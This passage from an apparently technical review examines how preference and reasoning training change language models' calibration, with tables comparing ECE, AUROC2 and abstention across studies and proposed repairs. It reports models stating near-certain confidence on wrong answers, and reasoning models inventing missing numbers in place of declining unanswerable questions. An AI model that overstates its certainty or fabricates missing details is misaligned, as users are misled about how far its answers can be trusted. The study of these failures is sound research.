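| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 points and ECE by 15.8 points. If most of the error after training is over-confidence, as it seems to be, average confidence must have risen by roughly 20 points. This is the clearest case in language models of claim (b), that accuracy and confidence both rise but confidence rises more.

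The test apparently had only 285 questions, five from each subject, since nearly all the published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05, and most of the base models can't be distinguished from perfectly calibrated ones. Most of the rises in ECE are too large to be chance. The gains in accuracy are less certain for any single model, but all six models gained. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format rather than from knowing more.

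The paper's ECE and Brier score evidently cover only the chosen option, although the paper describes them as covering all four. A Brier score of 0.42 across all four options would be impossible at the smaller Gemma assistant's accuracy. The paper's figures are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's for GPT-4.

If increasing capability harmed calibration, models that gained more accuracy should have lost more calibration. Gemma 3 (27B) gained 1.5 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 0.14, while Llama 3.1 (70B) gained 5.3 points and its ECE rose by only 0.05. The smaller Gemma had both the largest accuracy gain and the largest calibration loss, but there is no visible relation between the two among the other five models. Six models and 285 questions are too few to rule out a relation. Still, differences between developers' training methods seem to matter more for calibration than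 how much accuracy the training added.

Two papers about repairing calibration start by comparing it before and after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) plots this comparison for four model families, and *DiCal* (2026) plots it for supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of one Llama base model.

### Causes in the training and in the chat format

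DPO's loss shows how preference training can push probabilities to extremes. Suppose people compare answers A and B. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by some factor R, relative to the model before DPO. When someone prefers A, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × log R)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. If people always prefer A, a larger R always lowers the loss, so the loss never gives the model a reason to stop. If they prefer A only 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when σ(β × log R) is 0.7, which means:

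R = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

When β is 0.05, a value researchers have used, R is about 23 million. A model that started with even odds between A and B would end up almost certain of A, even though three in ten people preferred B. Real training stops long before that point, but it still pushes the model toward A, and nothing in the loss ties the final probability to the chance that A is correct.

Xiao and colleagues (2025) call a similar effect preference collapse. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, optimising a model for people's preferences concentrates its probability on the preferred answer, leaving little for alternatives that may be correct.

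The reward models used for RLHF are another cause. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that these often give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether or not the answers are right. Reinforcement learning then makes confident statements more common. Leng and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence is higher after RLHF than before it.

This bias can explain over-confident wording, but it explains the GPT-4 plots poorly. Those plots are based on the probabilities of single letters, and "A" sounds no more confident than "B". Rewarding one kind of bad answer also doesn't reliably cause miscalibration, since Sahoo's sycophancy training had no significant effect on ECE.

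Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat format contributed to the rise in ECE, so they ran the assistants with and without the chat template. The template accounted for only 2.7 points of the 15.8-point increase, and the training accounted for the other 13.1.

The researchers attribute the template's contribution to what they call ownership bias. They showed each assistant a question and a possible answer, either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the six models, confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy does not explain this result, because it would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

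Some of this bias may be reasonable. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's answer, so three quarters of those answers were wrong. In ordinary use, when an assistant gets 75% of such questions right, there is good reason for high confidence in an answer it seems to have chosen. The multiple-choice test penalises that confidence. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, which listed no options, at 8 to 20 points on average, so it is not just caused by the multiple-choice format. However, its size on MMLU probably exaggerates its importance.

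### Three kinds of training on the same data

The most direct comparison of training methods is *Know When You're Wrong*, by Xie, Liu and Yao at Amazon. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on the same data from seven tests. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in reasoning training, using a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For questions with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes".

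| | Accuracy | AUROC2 | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Capability rose in all three copies, and it rose most under supervised fine-tuning, which also improved self-knowledge most. A gain in capability therefore doesn't have to harm calibration.

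According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but ECE fell under both, and AUROC2 fell only under DPO. Qwen3 had already been trained with GRPO before the experiment. The results therefore show how more training affects a model that is already miscalibrated, not how GRPO or DPO would affect a well-calibrated base model.

The fall in AUROC2 under DPO came almost entirely from one test of school mathematics, where AUROC2 went from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tests, the average was 0.81 both before and after DPO. The training also differed from usual preference training because nobody compared answers. The preferred answer was the one used for supervised fine-tuning, and the rejected one was a random wrong option or, for open-ended questions, an empty string.

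Supervised fine-tuning also had an advantage, because its data included right and wrong answers, each followed by the correct "yes" or "no". The copy therefore learned to predict the same token that the researchers later used to measure its confidence, and the theory predicts good calibration in that situation. It is less clear how well this calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions, because all the test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data.

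### Whether token probabilities still express belief

All the ECEs above assume that a model's probability of giving an answer is its confidence in that answer. For an assistant, this may be false. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 80% likely to be right and B 20%. A text predictor should give A a probability of 80%. An assistant that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and says A with probability q, has an expected reward of:

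0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This is highest when q is 1, so the assistant should say A every time. Its token probability then reflects a decision about what to say. Similarly, a weather forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely but can only answer yes or no will say yes on every such day without being certain of rain.

An assistant that always puts 100% on its choice has an ECE equal to its error rate, if ECE counts only the chosen options. If the objection is right, then, the two numbers should be close. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, the smaller Gemma assistant had an error rate of 42% and an ECE of 0.42, and the larger one had an error rate of 26% and an ECE of 0.25. The Qwen assistants' ECEs were within about three percentage points of their error rates. GPT-4's ECE after RLHF fits the same pattern. The two Llama assistants' ECEs were only about half their error rates, so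 they had moved only part of the way toward full confidence.

The same reasoning applies to some measures that seem independent. An assistant that always gives its best answer will give the same answer in all 50 attempts, so it will also appear over-confident under Nakkiran and colleagues' method. Similarly, an assistant asked whether its answer is correct will almost always reply with whichever of "yes" and "no" is more likely.

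If the objection is right, the model should retain some information about which answers are doubtful, and AUROC2 can detect it because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Xie and colleagues' results for the original Qwen assistant show this. They sorted its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, but accuracy rose steadily across those nine, from 65% in the least confident to nearly 100% in the most confident. The assistant's probabilities still distinguished safe answers from doubtful ones, but the differences were too small to show at three decimal places.

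After DPO, the link between higher confidence and higher accuracy was weaker. On the same questions, accuracy in the eight most confident groups stayed between 92% and 96%, with little upward trend. Other researchers have also found that much of this link survives assistant training. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, which found that assistants' probabilities were poorly calibrated but still helped predict which multiple-choice answers were right.

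Most of the rise in ECE therefore seems to reflect a change in what token probabilities mean, with some loss of sensitivity in some cases. Where answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be correct, an operator can compensate by changing the probability below which answers are checked.

Stated confidence is a harder test for the objection because the best answer to "How likely is it that you are right?" is the true probability. An assistant that can estimate this probability accurately has no good reason to say 99% when it is right 70% of the time. Tian and colleagues' results support the objection, since in the assistants they studied, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. But Leng and colleagues found that RLHF also raised stated confidence, which counts against the objection.

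Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that training made stated confidence less well calibrated. When they asked for a percentage, average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the assistants, and it rose in all six pairs. But they again presented all four options in turn, and the assistants' confidence in these mutually exclusive answers added up to far more than 100%. Although this is inconsistent, it mostly concerns answers the assistants would never have given. The base models were also so badly calibrated by this method that they had little calibration to lose.

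A better test would compare the percentage confidence that a base model and the assistant built from it give for their own answers, using questions on which the two are equally accurate. Also testing the version between supervised fine-tuning and preference training would show which stage changed the stated confidence.

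## Reasoning training in language models

Reasoning training gives the clearest gain in capability of any further training applied to a finished language model. When Ma and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-8B this way, its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 49% to 60%. Researchers have found that reasoning training damages self-knowledge, but only on certain measures and in certain subjects. If gains in capability routinely caused such damage, it should be easy to find here.

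### How GRPO rewards right answers

Many of these studies use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. A program gives each one a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and A is the answer's advantage. An update then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage, within a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. The model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

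If two of the eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This calculation does not include confidence, so a model that writes "204, but I'm only 30% sure" gets the same reward as one that writes "204, and I'm certain". Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that nothing in the objective lowers the confidence of a wrong answer. The objective doesn't directly raise it either, so stated confidence can drift in either direction.

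Other expressions of doubt do lower the model's expected reward. "I don't know" earns 0, like a wrong answer, so its advantage in the example would be −0.58. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right does better on average. As with any right-or-wrong reward, spreading probability over several answers also lowers the expected reward. GRPO therefore discourages declining to answer and tends to raise token confidence.

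GRPO can cause over-confidence even when the reward depends on confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained reasoning models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events that depend partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule and so favours honest probabilities. GRPO made the models highly over-confident, while two other reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. The difference came from GRPO's division by s, the standard deviation of the rewards across the answers sampled for the same question.

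Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group of predictions is scattered closely around 80%. When the event happens, the reward rises with the prediction at a rate of 1/0.8, or 1.25. When it doesn't, the reward falls at a rate of 1/0.2, or 5. The second case is a quarter as common but has four times the effect, so the two cancel and the predictions stay at 80%. But s is also four times as large in the second case, because the same predictions then earn more widely spread rewards. Dividing by s gives each occurrence the same effect in both cases, and since the event happens more often than not, the predictions climb towards 100%.

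Ordinary reasoning training uses a right-or-wrong reward, so this bias doesn't arise there. The result still shows that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model over-confident.

### Qwen3-8B before and after

Ma and colleagues applied reasoning training to Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, with its option to reason at length switched off. They report that over about 120 updates, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only over-confidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They conclude that reasoning training makes over-confidence worse.

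They attribute these figures to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 problems. In their results table, however, 0.312 and 0.362 are averages over all five tests, and the PCE for AIME 2024 alone rises from 0.431 to 0.505.

| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token confidence, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token confidence, after | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
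| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Two of these averages, 0.776 and 0.263, are recalculated from the scores on the individual tests. The paper prints 0.796 and 0.248, which don't match those scores.

The PCE for token confidence is the only calibration error that got worse, but the reported figure can't be correct under the definition of PCE. It is larger than the ECE, and PCE is only one part of ECE. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the answers in over-confident groups, which would make the figure larger.

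Their token confidence is also hard to interpret. The paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.98 would require an average probability of about 99.998% per token, which is implausible for a competition problem. The figure is more likely an average per token, which would measure how predictable the model's wording is, including routine algebra and copied numbers, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

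Even at face value, the figures don't show over-confidence growing. On AIME 2024, confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by 15, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the gap between them narrowed. This is the opposite of claim (b), that both rise but confidence rises more. The narrower gap isn't evidence of better self-knowledge, though, because the hard-easy effect would produce it anyway. Across three models and tests of both mathematics and programming, ECE fell in 16 of 18 comparisons, but this isn't evidence of better self-knowledge either, for the same reason.

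The fall in AUROC2 is more worrying, because AUROC2 normally rises with accuracy. It fell slightly for token confidence, and for stated confidence it fell to 0.532, barely above the 0.5 expected from uninformative confidence. The model solved more problems, but its stated confidence hardly helped to identify which ones it had solved. But on three programming tests, accuracy and AUROC2 both rose.

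### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with GRPO on mathematics problems and compared their stated confidence before and after training. They used six mathematics tests and six others, including trivia and graduate-level science.

| Model and tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after |
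| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.2% | 56.9% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6% | 66.6% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.2% | 59.5% | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 43.5% | 47.6% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, other | 51.4% | 47.2% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Llama-8B, other | 46.0% | 40.5% | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

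On mathematics, all three models gained at least 11 points of accuracy, and ECE fell. If nearly all of the calibration error is over-confidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, or between 94% and 99% both before and after training. ECE would then have fallen because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high.

By the same calculation, Qwen3-8B's average confidence outside mathematics rose from about 85% to 95% while its accuracy fell by 4 points. The Llama model followed the same pattern less strongly. Calibration got worse, but so did capability on the same questions, so this isn't a case of (b). A developer who tested only mathematics, where capability improved, would miss the damage in other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, however, gained about 4 points on the other tests, and its ECE hardly changed.

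AUROC2 fell in five of the six rows. The exception was Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where stated confidence became more informative. Ma and colleagues trained the same model with the same method on the same subject and found that stated confidence became less informative. The two studies used different prompts and training problems, and the results are too unstable for either study to settle whether reasoning training reduces sensitivity in mathematics.

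Much of the over-confidence in what models state was present before researchers trained them further. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo3-7B. Before they did any reinforcement learning of their own, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. Fan and colleagues saw similar clustering in their starting model, and training with GRPO did not spread the values out. Stated confidence in mathematics starts near the top of the scale, so further training has little room to raise it.

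### Must training settle on a single solution?

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that over-confidence is built into this kind of training. They argue that, unless the objective rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on one complete, correct response.

The proof doesn't show that maximizing expected reward requires putting all the probability on one correct path. A model's expected reward on a problem is the total probability of all the correct paths. If there are two, a model that writes each of them half the time has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that always writes the same one. The proof relies on a theorem that optimization problems of this kind always have an optimum at a corner, where a single path has all the probability. That doesn't mean every optimum is at a corner, and the paper's own appendix states that any distribution over correct paths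 does equally well.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that all these distributions are optimal, so the reward does not favour any of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the same point. It also shows that if training penalises moving away from the starting model, the best policy approaches that model restricted to right answers as the penalty becomes very small. If the starting model wrote path 1 on 30% of attempts, path 2 on 10% and something wrong on the rest, the ideal trained model would write path 1 on 75% and path 2 on 25%. Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so their objective does not favour that mixture or any other.

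Models do lose variety in practice. After reasoning training, a model is more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but often less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Dymetman notes that it sometimes does worse than the base model when both get many attempts. Explaining this requires an argument about how training proceeds, which Lochab and colleagues provide.

Suppose both paths are right but path 1 is more probable. It appears more often in the group, so it gets more of the upward pushes, which makes it appear even more often in the next group. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, the expected change at each update is:

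change in log(p₁ / p₂) = η × A⁺ × K × (p₁ − p₂)

K is the group size, A⁺ is the advantage of a right answer, and η sets the size of the update. The gap grows faster as it widens. A path with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight only about 8% of the time, and when it doesn't appear, it loses probability to the paths that do. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy system with three right answers. The answer that started with the highest probability ended up with most of the probability, and when all three started equal, chance determined which one did.

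The formula treats A⁺, the advantage of a right answer, as fixed, but in GRPO it shrinks as the model improves. It is 1.73 when two of eight sampled answers are right, 0.38 when seven are, and zero when all eight are. A model that masters a problem quickly may therefore stop learning from it before it settles on a single path.

A model can also lose variety without becoming over-confident. If two reasoning paths lead to the same answer, dropping one needn't change how often the model gives that answer. If the model now solves a training problem every time, 100% is the right confidence for that problem. The model becomes over-confident only when it is just as certain on new problems but less accurate.

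Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen, because a model's probabilities change smoothly with its input while the right answer can change abruptly. Their argument is plausible for a training problem with a 3 changed to a 4, but a new exam problem isn't a small edit of an old one. Lee and Lee's results outside mathematics are better evidence that certainty can spread, although they concern stated confidence, which the proof doesn't cover.

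### Reasoning before answering

Writing out reasoning steps before answering can worsen calibration even in a model that has had no reasoning training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 50 samples that gave the most common answer. On mathematics problems, base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they worked through the problem first.

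Their theory predicts this, because under it a model is calibrated only if it can estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The model usually can't do that when the answer depends on a page of working, which is also why the working helps.

The base models that reasoned first were under-confident, whereas a trade-off between capability and calibration would predict over-confidence. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave something else. Suppose 60% of samples agree on the right answer and the rest scatter over different mistakes. Confidence is then 60%, although the most common answer is nearly certain to be right.

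Whether a model's 60% confidence is miscalibrated depends on which answer the user receives. A user who asks once gets the right answer 60% of the time, as the confidence indicates, but the most common of 50 answers is right more often than that.

Models trained as assistants were also under-confident on school problems when they reasoned first, but over-confident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. This pattern resembles the hard-easy effect and gives little support to the idea that reasoning first makes models over-confident in general.

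### Questions that have no answer

A model can also show self-knowledge by declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug prescribed by weight. The main measure, recall, is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

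Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions. On the questions in those subjects that did have answers, s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen2.5 32B. When a word problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up.

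These two models are an imperfect test of reasoning training because both learned by imitating reasoning written by other models, rather than by being rewarded for their own correct answers. Tülu 3, an open series with a version released after each training stage, provides more direct evidence. Instruction tuning and DPO mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, but the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced abstention.

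One would expect this from the reward. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for declining and gets no practice at recognising problems it should decline.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models express uncertainty more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. An instruction describing when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning models and ordinary assistants. At least part of the decline is therefore in how readily the models abstain, and their ability to recognize questions they shouldn't answer may have suffered less.

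When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of faulty mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The scores depend on a small language model that judged whether each response was an abstention. This judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from two ordinary assistants, but its accuracy could be different on reasoning models.

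### Reasoning models that express confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a trade-off. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same four families, on six sets of 1,000 questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC2).

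Better accuracy could explain some of this, but not the results on short factual questions, where reasoning does little to improve accuracy. The table includes one set of such questions, NonambigQA.

| Assistant and reasoning model | Accuracy, assistant | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, assistant | ECE, reasoning | AUROC2, assistant | AUROC2, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
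| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 64.0% | 57.0% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.643 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% | 45.2% | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.721 | 0.743 |

All three reasoning models were less over-confident than their counterparts, and their confidence was more informative. They were also less accurate, which should have had the opposite effect on both measures.

The benefit seems to come mainly from the reasoning that a model writes before stating its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and second thoughts from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on trivia questions, leaving only the steps that supported its answer, accuracy stayed at 73% but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. They also gave three ordinary assistants three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning to imitate. All three became better calibrated without additional training, so the improvement came entirely from how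 they answered. GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

The study also compares Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, which would be the cleanest test because the model is the same. But the figures for Qwen3's reasoning mode match those for another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked four reasoning models to state their confidence as a percentage and found them typically over-confident, often reporting more than 85% even on wrong answers. They also report that deeper reasoning made over-confidence worse in tests of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of effort.

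That second finding holds only for some questions. On graduate-level science, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose, and ECE rose more than accuracy did. Averaged over all five tests, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, confidence rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration when every answer is wrong, but this rise matters to users because more thinking made the same mistakes look more reliable.

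Both teams measured stated confidence, so the type of confidence measure doesn't explain their disagreement. Most of it comes from which models they compared. Mei and colleagues tested no matched assistants without reasoning training, and a reasoning model can be overconfident but less so than the assistant it replaces. Qwen2.5, one of the assistants in Yoon and colleagues' study, reported either 85% or 95% confidence on more than four fifths of trivia questions, so its calibration was easy to improve on. The two studies roughly agree about longer reasoning, since Yoon and colleagues found that forcing a model to keep reasoning after it had finished didn't reliably improve calibration.

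Lee and Lee's results are harder to reconcile with Yoon and colleagues'. Both studies used stated confidence and included trivia, but calibration outside mathematics was worse after reasoning training in Lee and Lee's study and better in reasoning models in Yoon and colleagues'. Lee and Lee compared each model with itself after training on mathematics alone, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared finished products that may differ in many other ways. Yoon and colleagues also used models about four times as large, and found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. They required the models to assess their confidence step by step, although removing this assessment made only a small difference in one of their tests.

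### Results for newer models

There is less evidence about newer commercial models, because outsiders can't test them before and after reasoning training. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.141 for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. More reasoning helped up to a point, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so these figures alone don't show better self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in the study and worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

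The benchmark also includes questions whose answers a model cannot know. On these, high-performing models tended to report 25% confidence, which stood for "I don't know", but their guesses were right far more often than that. They were therefore under-confident, the opposite of what one might expect from Kirichenko and colleagues' results. One difference is that this test gave the models an explicit way to say they didn't know, much as the instruction to abstain did in *AbstentionBench*.

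## Restoring calibration without losing the gain

If developers can restore calibration with little effort and keep the accuracy, the loss was a side effect of what training rewarded, not a necessary result of greater ability. The easiest repair adjusts only the confidence values, without changing the model. The other repairs retrain the model.

### Rescaling confidence after training

Temperature scaling corrects over-confidence with a single number, the temperature T, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities. For one probability of being right, the effect on the odds is:

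new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 80% (4 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1). Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this fitted temperature from the more familiar one, which people set by hand to make a model's text more or less varied.

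An answer that had 90% confidence before temperature scaling still ranks above one that had 80%, whatever the temperature. AUROC2 depends only on that order, so rescaling a single confidence score can't raise it.

On multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling can change which answers rank as more confident, because the rescaled confidence also depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. For example, a model might give the options on one question 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%, and the two options on another question 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 2, the top options get 44% and 55%, so the two questions swap places in the ranking. AUROC2 can therefore rise or fall slightly.

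Rescaling is most useful when a model's confidence still varies between answers, but by too little to notice. Confidences of 99.99% and 99.999999% look identical, but at a temperature of 4 they become 91% and 99%. Early evidence suggested that preference training often leaves a model in this state. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on several tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

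However, one temperature doesn't suit every task. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open assistants on multiple-choice questions, with the temperature fitted either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with written responses.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from similar questions |
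| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

With a suitable temperature, all four models became fairly well calibrated without losing accuracy. The temperature chosen using Alpaca made calibration worse in two of them. Alpaca is a severe test because it differs from the multiple-choice questions in both format and subject, but people ordinarily use assistants with many formats.

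A more flexible version of temperature scaling predicts a separate temperature for each token. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests and kept the gains from RLHF.

### Tuning the model on confidence

Several teams have tried to undo the harm from preference training by changing the model or its reward. Leng and colleagues correct the reward model, which otherwise scores confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tune the assistant again on knowledge from the relevant subject. They argue that this can restore calibration without reducing performance, but only up to a point. Models fine-tuned further for performance enter what they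 call a non-calibratable regime, where the training needs an explicit penalty on expected calibration error.

This boundary would mean that greater ability does harm calibration, but later results make it hard to judge. When Jin and colleagues, who include Xiao, retested the method on questions similar to the training questions, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 45% to 56%, but ECE was about 0.24 for all four models. The comparison doesn't show whether a fitted temperature would have removed that error. Jin and colleagues' own method, which trains a model to spread its probability more evenly, did better on unfamiliar questions. It lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy fell by 8 points. On Vicuna, it improved calibration with no loss of accuracy.

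Stated confidence is easier to train directly. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B each training question many times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. They then looked up how accurate the model was at that level of consistency, and fine-tuned it to give its most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence. After training, the model needs only one attempt per question to give both.

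The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia together. The last three tests covered subjects outside the training data.

| Test | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic questions | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
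| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so easier questions can't explain the higher AUROC2. The starting calibration was unusually bad, though. An ECE of 0.75 on school mathematics means the model got at most about a quarter of the problems right, probably because the answer format left no room to work through them.

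The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On common misconceptions, ECE rose, although not significantly. The improvement carried over even less to a different way of expressing confidence. Models that had learned to state a percentage mostly got no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice didn't improve the percentages. Training on both tasks gave better results on the new subjects, with an ECE of 0.15 in medicine and law. The models seem to have learned something narrower than a general habit of consulting their own uncertainty. Calibration training in people similarly helped with only some related tasks.

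### Rewarding honest confidence

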